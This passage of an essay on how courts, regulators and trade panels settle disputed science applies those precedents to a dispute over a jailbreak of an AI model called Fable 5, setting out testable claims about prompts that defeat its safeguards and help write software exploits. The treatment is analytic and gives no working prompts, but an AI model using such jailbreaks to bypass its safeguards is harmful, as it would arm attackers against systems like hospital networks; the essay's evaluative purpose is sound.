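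Marino and Becker then rewrote the list to claim that people exposed to the field of a specified line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from an unexposed group in growth, biological stress, nervous and cardiovascular function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. A study could now refute these claims by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

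The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one opponent believed weak fields could not possibly affect the body, but he told Mazur he did not believe that. Of the four opponents, two found the new claims specific enough to reject as untrue for humans. Another still thought them "almost impossible to judge" and asked for an exact field strength and exposure period and a complete list of measurements. The fourth did not comment.

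The disagreement therefore narrowed much more in wording than in substance. Nobody is recorded as changing his mind about whether the lines were dangerous, but the two sides now had something they could test. Two of the three people who wrote this account had been on one side of the argument, although Mazur acted independently of them during the exchange.

The experiment stopped short of a debate because the experts who thought the lines were safe did not want one. One called an adversary approach "anti-science". Another thought a hearing might give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and a third worried that an untried court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur and colleagues suspect that these experts also saw little to gain.

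Later trials of the format on university campuses followed the same pattern. They included hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemical leak at Love Canal and the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Mazur reports that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side always had to be prodded. Opponents also found they disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected. Nobody could resolve the few claims still in dispute at the end, usually because the data did not exist.

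Although he had helped design the court, this led him to conclude that it didn't need judges if they would nearly always have to write that existing knowledge could not answer the question. He would keep only the referee and the two lists, one of agreed facts and one of disputed facts.

### Two boards that did rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer than anyone else to running a science court on a pending decision. Each of its Public Boards of Inquiry had three outside scientists, who heard evidence and issued a report. Unlike Kantrowitz's model, the boards also advised the FDA on whether to approve the product.

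The FDA approved the sweetener aspartame in July 1974. Two objectors then asked for a hearing, according to an FDA timeline, citing brain tumours in rats and a small monkey study that they thought pointed to convulsions and intellectual disability. The agency thought they had not shown a danger but proposed a board in December. The board did not meet until early 1980, and in the meantime doubts arose about the quality of research by the manufacturer, G.D. Searle. University pathologists reviewed 12 of Searle's studies and found few if any errors that would significantly affect the results, according to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

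The board had to decide whether aspartame could cause brain damage or brain tumours, and so whether the FDA should allow it. It concluded that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but that Searle's studies had not ruled out tumours, and it voted 3–0 against approval until there was more research. Searle had the burden of proof, so it lost even though the board had not found that aspartame caused tumours.

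In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, approved aspartame anyway. His published decision, FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), begins its discussion of brain tumours with how often they occur in untreated rats of the strain Searle used. It then reviews the studies of aspartame and of DKP, a substance aspartame breaks down into. Hayes concluded that, given the natural rate, the evidence showed with reasonable certainty that aspartame did not cause the tumours. Whether a given number of tumours is alarming depends on how many rats would have developed them without aspartame, just as the danger of a jailbreak depends on what attackers could already do.

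Hayes may have been right, but if the board was mistaken, the mistake was not obvious. UPI (1987) reported that three of the six members of his own review team, all statisticians, agreed with the board that Searle had not proved its case. One of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". Hayes had been in office for less than three months. Because he had to publish his reasons, anyone who disagreed could see that the argument was mainly about the background rate and how to read particular rat studies. The Commerce Department published nothing comparable about Fable 5.

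A second board considered Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive made by Upjohn. In *Report of the Public Board of Inquiry on Depo-Provera*, Weisz, Ross and Stolley answered seven questions from the commissioner, including whether studies of beagles and monkeys indicated a risk to women. They recommended against approval in October 1984, after a three-year review. Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985) quotes them as calling most of the company's required studies "uncoordinated" and "haphazard".

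A British panel had held its own public hearing on the drug in 1983. According to a government answer in Hansard (1984), the minister understood that the British review had included the evidence the American board considered. Britain licensed the drug for long-term use in 1984, so the two panels led to opposite results after apparently seeing much the same evidence. *Depo Provera* reports that British advisers accepted Upjohn's argument that beagles are a poor guide to human risk, so the disagreement was partly about science. The panels may also have differed on how much uncertainty to accept about a drug for healthy women.

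Upjohn withdrew its American application in 1986. The FDA approved the contraceptive in October 1992, after World Health Organization research on more than 11,000 women found no greater risk of breast cancer than with birth control pills, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The new studies supplied the evidence that the board had identified as missing.

### The climate debate that the White House stopped

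In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that a "red team" of scientists attack an official climate assessment and a "blue team" defend it. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, liked the idea and talked about televising the debate. The debate never took place, and the *New York Times* reported in 2018 that the White House chief of staff, John Kelly, had stopped it.

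Koonin argued that organised criticism would not harm a strong science. Many climate scientists replied that their field had already been through years of review, and that a debate between equal teams would make a small minority look like half the field. The plan also conflicted with Kantrowitz's second rule, because Pruitt would have been organising a debate about his own publicly stated doubt that carbon dioxide was a primary cause of warming.

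### Objections and replies

Critics of the science court said from the start that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. The physicist Barry Casper argued that someone has to choose which questions are significant, and that this choice generally depends on political and moral judgements. Mazur replies that only blatant policy preferences need to be removed from the factual statements. He says that values both sides share can stay without causing trouble, and that the campus trials never had a serious problem separating facts from values.

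Both seem to be right. Mazur's trials show that people who disagree about policy can agree on the wording of a factual question. But Minnesota's farmers wanted to discuss whether the power line was needed, and a science court limited to health would have replaced that objection with a different one. In an AI dispute, a government writing the questions could ask only what the model can do, while a developer could limit them to what the model can do that weaker models can't.

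Another objection is that the format rewards debating skill. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, called adversary procedures "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth because they are designed to be fair to the parties. Kantrowitz's answer was to use scientists as judges, who should be harder to impress than a jury. Written claims and replies also help, since quick speaking matters less in writing. Sevier (2014) found in experiments that litigants significantly preferred a redesigned science court to other ways of deciding. The redesign combined argument by the parties with questioning led by the judges. This is useful evidence about legitimacy, but people can like a procedure that gets the facts wrong.

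The worry about doubt is more serious. Michaels and Monforton (2005) describe how the tobacco industry and makers of other hazardous products fought regulation by attacking the science behind it. These companies did not need to win the scientific argument as long as it looked unfinished. A science court could give such a company a public forum for the same tactic. Wagner (2005) similarly argues against letting interest groups judge the quality of research through adversary procedures, because this bypasses the collective judgement of scientists.

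Mazur and colleagues use an invented example to show how a finding of no harm might still alarm readers. An opponent of apple juice claims that drinking five gallons a year harms people. The judges can't check every conceivable illness, so they can report only that they found no harm. Readers may take that as a warning, although there was never any reason to suspect apple juice.

Defenders can reply that interested parties manufacture doubt even without a hearing, and that a hearing at least forces them to state their doubts precisely and answer questions. Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, a recent essay that revives Kantrowitz's proposal, argues that keeping scientific disagreements out of public view encourages distrust and conspiracy theories. The referee could also refuse to send a claim to the judges until its sponsor said what evidence would refute it. This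 rule would have stopped both the apple juice case and Marino and Becker's first list.

Experience in the few years after the proposal suggests that a science court would have too little authority, though some critics had feared it would have too much. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the proposal as an attempt to bring back authoritarianism in science, and others compared it to the trial of Galileo. In Minnesota, however, nobody could make the parties attend, and nothing would have obliged them to accept the result. The FDA's boards could rule because the agency had legal power to convene them, but their advice did not bind the commissioner. Like a referee laboratory's result, a science court's ruling would bind nobody without a law or the parties' prior consent. Jurs would avoid this problem by creating a permanent federal court for complex scientific cases.

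Even sympathetic writers had doubts about whether a science court was worth the effort. Martin (1977) raises this question in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, which defends Kantrowitz's model and works through an imaginary case.

### One AI claim in numbered statements

Suppose a government says of a model like Fable 5, "This jailbreak gives attackers a capability no public tool gives." A referee would send the claim back as too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the attackers or the capability, and "no public tool" covers every program anyone has ever released. The developer's likely reply, that the jailbreak poses no significant risk, would have the same problem.

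After a round or two of letters, the claim might look like this. The numbers are invented, and June 12 stands for the date of the government's decision.

| | Statement | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the recorded prompts, the version of the model on sale on June 12 answers requests its safeguards should block in at least half of 100 attempts. | Live test |
| 2 | Testers with the jailbreak, 20 hours and a fixed budget can write a working exploit for at least one of 30 chosen software flaws. | Live test |
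| 3 | Testers with the same time and budget, but only the public tools on an agreed list, can't write one for that flaw. | Live test, within limits |
| 4 | The list includes every public tool that could plausibly have done this on June 12. | Argument, then a test of any tool the developer adds |
| 5 | The 30 flaws are similar to those an attacker would look for in real systems. | Argument among experts |
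| 6 | The attackers who worry the government have about as much skill and money as the testers. | Argument and intelligence |
| 7 | The extra capability justifies withdrawing the model. | Outside the court's remit, because it is policy |

A live test would best settle the first two statements, because it would show whether the prompts work on the saved version of the model and whether the exploit runs. A recording of the model breaking into something, or failing to, would be better evidence than a day of argument from an advocate about why it ought to be able to.

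The third statement needs more care because it is a negative, and even 30 failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate of about 10%. The developer needs only one confirmed success to refute it. In most disputes about dangerous capabilities the developer has to prove an absence, but here the government does, because the statement says "no public tool".

Luck can also make a useless jailbreak look useful. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of exploiting each of 30 flaws, with or without the jailbreak. The jailbreak team will then exploit, on average, about five flaws that the other team misses (30 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 4.8). A government that cited one of those five would be citing a difference due to luck, so the testers should repeat the comparison on any such flaw with fresh teams before anyone treats it as evidence.

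The other factual claims require human testimony. A laboratory can't learn by testing the model whether a set of test flaws resembles those in hospital software, but someone who defends hospital networks can say, and an opposing expert can ask how many such networks they have seen. Cross-examination is good at testing this kind of testimony and at finding out what the testers left out of their report, such as how many prompts they tried before they found the ones they recorded.

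This exercise would have settled much of the June 2026 dispute before any hearing. If a neutral tester had confirmed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, that would have refuted the third statement for the one exploit Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked much more would then have had to name a flaw that showed it.

AI disputes also differ from those of the 1970s in how quickly the parties can get missing data. Testing Marino and Becker's revised claims would have required a study of people who had lived near a power line for years, so a judge in 1977 could only have written that the answer was unknown. Testers with access to the model could probably finish most of the work in the table within a week or two. An AI science court should therefore run its tests after the two sides exchange their numbered claims and before the hearing. Judges would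 still have work to do on the fourth, fifth and sixth statements. Mazur's reason for dropping them would apply mainly to the sixth, where the evidence about attackers may not exist.

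## How trade panels and international courts decide disputed science

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed in advance to take part in its dispute process, unlike the two sides of Minnesota's power-line dispute, who could stay away from the science court because neither had promised to attend. When one government bans a product as dangerous and another thinks the danger is exaggerated, the second can bring a case before a panel, normally of three people who know trade law or policy. The panel must decide whether the ban has a scientific basis, although its members are rarely scientists.

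### A bargain over risk

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* sets trade rules for food safety and animal and plant health measures. According to Victor's *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, it lets governments protect their people more strictly than international standards recommend, but they must base the stricter rule on a scientific risk assessment and treat comparable risks comparably.

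Five provisions matter most for disputed science:

- **Article 2.2:** a government may not maintain a measure without sufficient scientific evidence, unless the measure is provisional.
- **Article 5.1:** a measure must be based on a risk assessment that suits the circumstances.
- **Article 5.5:** a government must avoid arbitrary differences in how strictly it guards against different risks, if those differences discriminate or restrict trade in disguise.
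- **Article 5.7:** when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, a government may act provisionally on what it has. It must then look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.
- **Article 11.2:** in a scientific dispute, the panel should seek advice from experts it has chosen in consultation with the parties.

Each government decides how much risk to accept, and may accept none. But it can't ban a product without some evidence that the risk exists.

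### Five experts on beef

The best-known case under these rules is EC–Hormones. Many American and Canadian farmers gave their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities, now the European Union (EU), banned meat from animals treated with any of six hormones, three natural and three synthetic, because it feared that traces in the meat could cause cancer. JECFA, a committee of scientists that advises two UN agencies on food additives, had reviewed five of the six and concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good practice. The Codex Alimentarius Commission set standards based on JECFA's work.

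The United States put 100% duties on some European foods from 1989 to 1996 in response to Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. It challenged the ban at the WTO in January 1996, and Canada soon brought a parallel case.

The WTO panel report *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997) describes how the panel chose its experts. Codex and the International Agency for Research on Cancer suggested names, and the United States and the EU could object to them. Each side was also invited to nominate one expert, and the panel picked two more. At the EU's request, it then added a fifth, who specialised in whether hormones cause cancer.

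The EU had asked the panel for stricter conditions that would exclude citizens of the countries involved, people with significant ties to hormone manufacturers, and members of the JECFA group behind a 1988 report on the hormones. The panel clearly didn't accept the citizenship rule, since the five experts came from France, Germany, the United States, Canada and Australia.

The panel drafted its questions with input from both sides and sent them to each expert separately. The experts answered in writing, then met the panel and the parties for two days in February 1997. They wrote no joint report because the panel preferred to hear a range of opinions, and this made their disagreements easy to see. For example, when the experts were asked what would happen if farmers misused the hormones, François André thought residues could rise enough to create a potential hazard, but Len Ritter thought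 occasional violations were unlikely to put consumers at risk.

George Lucier said that a woman might have 30% of her oestrogen receptors occupied at a given moment, and that eating treated meat might raise the figure to 30.01% or 30.001%. No instrument could detect the difference, and nobody knew how it related to cancer. The panel had to decide whether such a small possible effect could justify a ban.

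### What the appeal changed

The panel ruled against the EU in August 1997, and both sides appealed. In the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), three appeal judges agreed that the ban broke the rules but rejected much of the panel's reasoning.

The panel had put the burden of proof on the EU because its ban was stricter than the Codex standards. The appeal judges instead required the complaining countries to first present enough evidence to win if the EU gave no effective answer. The EU had to defend itself only after they had done so.

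Lucier had estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, and the panel had dismissed this as "not a scientifically identified risk". The WTO Appellate Body also ruled that a government doesn't have to show that a risk reaches a minimum size, but must show more than the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can't prove a substance will never do harm.

Under the most important ruling for AI, a government may act in good faith on a view that most scientists reject, as long as the view comes from "qualified and respected sources". The judges thought this especially reasonable when the danger is life-threatening and appears imminent. A government can also rely on a risk assessment by another country or an international organisation, and doesn't have to show that its officials read it before they acted.

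The judges reasoned that whether a ban has scientific support doesn't depend on what the government was thinking when it imposed it. But their rule is questionable because it lets a government act first and look for reasons after someone complains. That gives the government less incentive to check the evidence before it acts, when checking would do the most good.

The panel had tried to separate risk assessment, which it considered scientific, from risk management, which it considered policy. The appeal judges found no basis for this distinction in the agreement. They said an assessment should cover risk not only in the laboratory but "in the real world where people live and work and die". An assessment could therefore include the chance that farmers would inject too much of a hormone or that inspectors would miss it.

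### Why the ban still failed

The EU lost even under these more generous rules. Most if not all of the studies it cited concluded that the hormones were safe when farmers used them properly. The reports it cited from the International Agency for Research on Cancer found that the hormones could cause cancer, but they examined the hormones in general, not the traces left in meat. The WTO Appellate Body called these reports "relevant" but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". Lucier's opinion didn't provide the missing evidence, because he had not himself studied residues in meat from treated cattle.

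The judges accepted that misuse was a legitimate reason for concern, but they rejected the EU's argument about it because the EU had never properly assessed how often misuse happened or how dangerous it was. The closest thing to an assessment was a conference paper that set out a theoretical framework for studying the problem.

AI developers and governments disagree about misuse in much the same way. The claim that a model is safe if its safeguards work resembles the claim that hormones are safe if farmers follow good practice. Under the reasoning in EC–Hormones, a government would be entitled to consider the risk of safeguards failing, but it would have to assess how likely they were to fail and what an attacker could then do.

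For the sixth hormone, MGA, there was almost no evidence. The United States and Canada declined to submit their studies, saying they were confidential. The EU complained that the panel had allowed this, but it lost on MGA too because it had no risk assessment. This would be a bad precedent for AI, where the developer controls access to the model. A developer could refuse to let the government test its model and then win because the government had no tests.

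The judges also found that the panel had misreported its own experts. The panel had written that the risk of misuse would be about the same whether the EU banned the hormones or allowed them under conditions, but the experts had either said they were speculating or added strong reservations. The judges did not consider the mistake serious enough to invalidate the panel's work, but it shows how easily people who aren't scientists can leave out a scientist's caveats.

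### Seventeen studies and a trade deal

The EU had until May 13, 1999 to comply with the WTO ruling, but it kept its ban on hormone-treated meat. Arbitrators estimated the annual harm to American exports at $116.8 million, and in July the WTO allowed the United States to put 100% duties on European goods worth that much, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* gives Canada's figure as C$11.3 million. The duties penalized European exporters who had nothing to do with hormones, which is how the WTO normally enforces its rulings.

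Meanwhile, the EU tried to produce the evidence it had lacked. It paid for 17 studies of the six hormones, and its scientific committee published an opinion in 1999 and reviewed it twice. The committee concluded that oestradiol-17β, one of the natural hormones, could both start tumours and make them grow, but it couldn't estimate the size of the risk. The studies also suggested that farmers often misplaced hormone implants or used them repeatedly, which could put highly contaminated meat on the market.

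In 2003 the EU replaced the old ban with a permanent ban on meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β and a provisional one for the other five hormones. It said it now complied, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties. The EU, this time as the complainant, requested consultations in November 2004, according to USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*.

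### Experts reviewing their own work

The new panel found it very hard to choose experts. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent in CVs and conflict-of-interest information. Every candidate except one drew an objection from at least one party, according to the WTO Appellate Body's 2008 ruling. The parties objected to candidates for having too little expertise, links to a government, funding from drug companies, or work for JECFA, the joint FAO/WHO expert committee on food additives. Only six of the available candidates had extensive expertise in analysing risk, and all six drew objections.

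In March 2006 the panel chose six experts. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in JECFA's evaluations of the hormones. The EU's main argument was that JECFA's work was outdated or incomplete, so it objected that the two men would be reviewing themselves. The panel was "puzzled" by this. It replied that scientists are used to changing their minds when new evidence appears, that JECFA reaches its conclusions collectively, and that the panel needed people who knew JECFA's work well.

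The WTO Appellate Body sided with the EU. It acknowledged that experts are hard to find, but held that this couldn't override a party's right to an impartial hearing. The two experts had answered most of the panel's questions, and the panel had relied on them extensively. The Appellate Body concluded that consulting them had "compromised the adjudicative independence and impartiality of the Panel".

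This seems right, particularly because the panel had separately asked JECFA, as an institution, for information, and everyone could treat its answers as coming from an interested source. An adjudicator of AI disputes could do the same. If a dispute depended on a test by UK AISI, the people who ran the test should explain it as witnesses, and someone else should advise on whether the test was sound.

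### A test that doesn't ask who is right

The same ruling restated how a panel should review a government's science. The appeal judges held that a panel should check whether the government's risk assessment rested on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence, even if the panel would have reached a different conclusion. The 2008 panel had generally followed the majority of its experts and, when they disagreed, had sometimes chosen the view it thought best supported. The judges thought this came too close to the panel doing its own risk assessment.

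They divided the job into four questions:

1. What scientific evidence did the government rely on?
2. Does it come from a qualified and respected source, with rigorous enough methods to count as reputable science?
3. Does the government's reasoning follow from that evidence?
4. Do the results of the assessment support the measure it took?

Experts can help with each of these, but the panel shouldn't ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion. This approach builds on the standard from the 1998 ruling, under which a panel must neither redo the government's investigation nor simply defer to it. The WTO Appellate Body said in that ruling that panels are "poorly suited" to redo such investigations.

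The judges threw out the panel's findings against the 2003 ban, but they didn't decide whether the ban was lawful. More than a decade after the first complaint, the WTO had given no final answer on whether the EU's new evidence was good enough. In May 2009 the United States and the EU made a deal that did not require the EU to lift its ban. As USTR describes it, the EU gave more duty-free access to beef produced without certain growth hormones, the United States reduced its list of punitive duties, and both suspended the litigation.

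### Apples, biotech crops and corn

The evidence in Japan–Apples was one-sided. Japan admitted American apples only from orchards that met strict conditions on inspections and buffer zones, because it feared fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. A WTO panel consulted four experts and found a negligible risk that ripe, healthy-looking apples would spread the disease. It called Japan's measures clearly disproportionate to that risk, and the Appellate Body upheld the ruling in November 2003. Japan also argued that its rules were provisional, but that argument failed because scientists had already studied fire blight extensively. Under Article 5.7, a government can't call the evidence insufficient merely because some doubt remains.

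Deciding whether a measure is "disproportionate" is still partly a policy judgement. A laboratory can estimate the chance that an apple will carry a disease, but deciding how many inspections that chance justifies is partly a judgement about cost. The panel avoided most of this difficulty because the risk was so close to zero. A panel would have much more difficulty with a jailbreak that had a 5% chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack.

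EC–Biotech concerned the EU's slow approvals of genetically modified crops and national bans on crops that the EU had already approved. The United States requested consultations in May 2003, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) calls the panel's September 2006 report by far the longest in the WTO's history. The panel found that none of the national bans rested on a proper risk assessment, according to a WTO summary (2006). The EU's own scientific committees had judged the crops safe and did not change their view after reviewing the national governments' arguments. A government is in a weak position when its own specialists disagree with it, as the US government's specialists apparently did about Fable 5's safeguards.

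A more recent case arose under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which has similar rules. In February 2023, a Mexican presidential decree immediately banned genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas and told government agencies to phase it out of other food and animal feed. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Genetically Engineered Corn*, report that the United States won all seven of its claims, six under the agreement's food and plant safety chapter and one about market access. The USMCA panel's *Mexico — measures concerning genetically engineered corn* (2024) concluded that Mexico had not based its measures on international standards or on a suitable risk assessment.

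Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but said the government would respect it. According to Opportimes, the ministry pointed out that the same system had ruled in Mexico's favour in an earlier dispute over cars. In February 2025 Mexico declared the disputed measures void, and USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* credits Mexico with moving towards a resolution. Mexico also had a great deal of trade with the United States to protect, but a country has more reason to accept a defeat if it expects to use the same system again. An AI developer that could never sue the government under the same rules would have less reason to accept one.

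### Scientists as advocates and as witnesses

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has no equivalent of the SPS Agreement's rule on experts. It can appoint its own experts but has rarely done so. Two of its cases show how much depends on the way the parties present theirs.

In Pulp Mills, Argentina objected to Uruguay's approval of two paper-pulp mills on the river between the two countries, saying the mills would pollute it. Both countries submitted a large amount of conflicting scientific evidence. Some of the scientists addressed the judges as members of their country's legal team, so the other side couldn't cross-examine them as witnesses. The Court said in its judgment that it would have been more useful to hear them as expert witnesses.

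In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice weighed the evidence without appointing an expert. According to its press release, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to cooperate with Argentina while the pulp mills were being planned, but not its duties to protect the environment. Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented, partly because they thought the Court couldn't properly assess such complicated evidence without expert help.

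Australia sued Japan in May 2010 over JARPA II, a large whaling programme in the Antarctic, according to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). For this programme, Japan used an exception in an international convention that lets governments permit whaling for scientific research. Australia called two scientists, Marc Mangel and Nick Gales, and Japan called Lars Walløe. All three gave written statements, then faced cross-examination and questions from the judges.

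The Court asked whether JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable ways to achieve Japan's stated aims, and did not try to decide whether the programme was good science. Japan's own expert, Walløe, acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill. Japan had also caught far fewer whales of some species than planned, yet continued as if this did not affect the research. As quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, the Court accepted that JARPA II "can broadly be characterized as scientific research" but found that Japan had not shown its design to be reasonable. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

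Cross-examination worked in the whaling case because the judges had a narrow question and much of the answer was in Japan's own documents. A lawyer could ask why the plan called for a certain number of whales, and the lack of a good answer mattered. The same method would work for a developer's safety case or a government's order, but not for a question that a live test could settle.

### How long the cases took

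The times below run from the first formal complaint to the final ruling, and leave out the years of argument on either side.

| Case | Time to ruling | Experts | Outcome | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC–Hormones, 1996–1998 | 2 years | 5 chosen for the panel | EU ban had no adequate risk assessment | EU kept a ban; duties from 1999, deal in 2009 |
| Japan–Apples, 2002–2003 | 1 year 9 months | 4 chosen by the panel | Measures out of proportion to the risk | Japan changed its rules in 2005, after losing a second time |
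| EC–Biotech, 2003–2006 | 3 years 4 months | 6 chosen by the panel | Approval delays and national bans broke the rules | EU settled with Canada and Argentina, but not the United States |
| Continued Suspension, 2004–2008 | 3 years 11 months | 6 chosen by the panel, 2 of them improperly | No ruling on whether the new EU ban was lawful | Deal in 2009 |
| Pulp Mills, 2006–2010 | Nearly 4 years | None appointed | Uruguay failed to cooperate but did not break its environmental duties | The completed mill stayed open |
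| Whaling, 2010–2014 | 3 years 10 months | None appointed; 3 called by the parties | Japan's permits were unlawful | Japan ended JARPA II, then began a new programme in 2015 |

The Mexican corn case took 16 months from the request for a panel to the final report. That is quick for a trade dispute but about 27 times as long as the Fable 5 order lasted.

Winning a case didn't reliably change what the losing government did. The European Union's *European Communities* (2024) shows that the EU was still filing progress reports on the American biotech complaint in January 2024, more than 17 years after the ruling. But the rulings sometimes improved the evidence. The EU's hormone studies were much more relevant in 2003 than in 1997, largely because the appeal judges had explained what was missing.

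### Applying the four questions to Fable 5

A reviewer could have applied the 2008 test to the Commerce Department's order without testing the model. The evidence seems to have been Amazon's paper, any conclusions the National Security Agency drew from it, and any tests the government ran itself. Amazon's researchers were qualified, so the department could have relied on them even if most outside experts disagreed. The hundred or so cybersecurity leaders who signed the open letter would not have won the case just because there were many of them.

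The order would have had difficulty with the third question. Officials feared the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, but the known output of Amazon's bypass was much more modest. Citing the power of Mythos to show that the bypass was dangerous is like citing the general cancer risk of a hormone to show that beef is dangerous. The evidence is relevant, but it doesn't show how much of that power the bypass unlocked. If the government had secret tests that filled this gap, the order would probably have passed.

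It would have had trouble with the fourth question too, because a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards can't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The department's separate worry about foreign military intelligence might explain that, but that worry would need its own evidence.

Anthropic could also have asked why the government restricted its model and not others that could produce the same exploit. This argument, similar to the one in Article 5.5, would be harder to win. In EC–Hormones, the panel found it arbitrary to ban added hormones while allowing unlimited natural hormones in food such as eggs and broccoli. The WTO Appellate Body called that comparison absurd. Officials would similarly reject any comparison between Fable 5 and a small model like Claude Haiku 4.5.

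The main objection to this kind of review is that governments could pass it too easily. AI specialists disagree so widely that a government could find a respected one to support almost any order. A developer could then lose even if its model was safe, because the reviewer would ask only whether the government's fear was reasonable. This is a real drawback, but the EU failed the test in 1998 with several respected scientists on its side, because none of them had studied the particular risk. When the parties disagree about one measurable fact, a referee laboratory could run a retest alongside the review of the government's reasons.

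The alternative is for a panel of trade lawyers to decide for itself what a model can do, but the panel would have to choose between experts on questions it didn't understand.

### Who could sue, and what they could win

Only governments can bring disputes to the WTO or the International Court of Justice, so Anthropic could not have sued its own government in either. A country whose companies lost access to Fable 5 might have brought a trade complaint, but only if it thought the case was worth a quarrel with the US government. DeepSeek would need the Chinese government to act for it. The SPS Agreement does not cover software, so governments would need a new agreement before they could hold one another to its risk assessment rules in AI cases.

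The WTO's appeal system has also stopped working. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case, and it lost that quorum on December 11, 2019 because the Trump administration had blocked new appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The Biden administration continued the policy. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal, since the Appellate Body cannot hear it. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not.

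A government could avoid scientific review by invoking national security. WTO rules let members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". In Russia–Traffic in Transit, Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia, and Russia argued that the panel couldn't review the matter. In 2019 the panel rejected that argument and decided for itself that an emergency existed. It then left Russia broad discretion over how to respond, as long as Russia acted in good faith, and ruled in Russia's favor.

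Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, so the United States would almost certainly have invoked the security exception. The 2019 ruling would let a panel check whether a real emergency existed, but probably not whether Amazon's bypass was dangerous enough to justify the order. The United States maintains that panels can't review security claims at all. When panels ruled in 2022 that its steel and aluminium tariffs didn't qualify for the exception, it rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

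The WTO also generally offers no compensation for past losses. If another country had challenged the June order and won after two years, the WTO would have told the United States to withdraw an order it had already lifted. A body that only reviewed a government's reasons could be much faster, because it would mostly need documents and a hearing. The trade cases took years partly because the panels had to find experts, question them on dozens of points, and write up the answers, and then the appeal judges told the panels they had asked for too much.

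## How judges test expert evidence and review official findings

An American developer can take its own government to court, though not to the WTO. Judges deal with disputed science in trials, where they decide which experts the jury may hear, and in reviews of official decisions, where they decide whether officials had the legal power and good enough grounds to act. A challenge to an order like the one against Fable 5 would be a review. The trial rules still matter because they are a long-running attempt by people without scientific training to tell sound methods from poor ones.

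### From general acceptance to Rule 702

James Frye, a murder defendant, wanted a jury to hear that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. In 1923 a federal appeals court upheld the decision to keep the evidence out, because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among experts in its field. Many American courts used general acceptance as their standard for decades. It spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it can exclude a good new method until the profession accepts it.

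The Supreme Court dropped the Frye test for federal courts in 1993. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow, two families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's birth defects. The Court made judges responsible for checking that an expert's method is reliable and bears on the question in the case. It suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
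- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

A judge can give these factors different weights or use others. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), a case about a failed tyre, extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to cover engineers and people whose expertise comes from experience. That would include someone skilled at breaking AI safeguards.

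Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The expert needs enough facts and a reliable method, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of that method to the case. A December 2023 amendment made it explicit that whoever offers the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The committee behind the amendment thought that too many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury.

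### A capability evaluation in the witness box

Suppose a hospital sues a developer after an attack, arguing that the developer should have known its model could break into hospital networks. The hospital's expert has tested the model on a simulated network and wants to tell the jury that the model has this ability.

The expert would do well on testability, because anyone with access to the model can check a claim that it completes a certain attack at least once in ten attempts with a given budget. A claim that the model is "dangerous" would be too vague to test.

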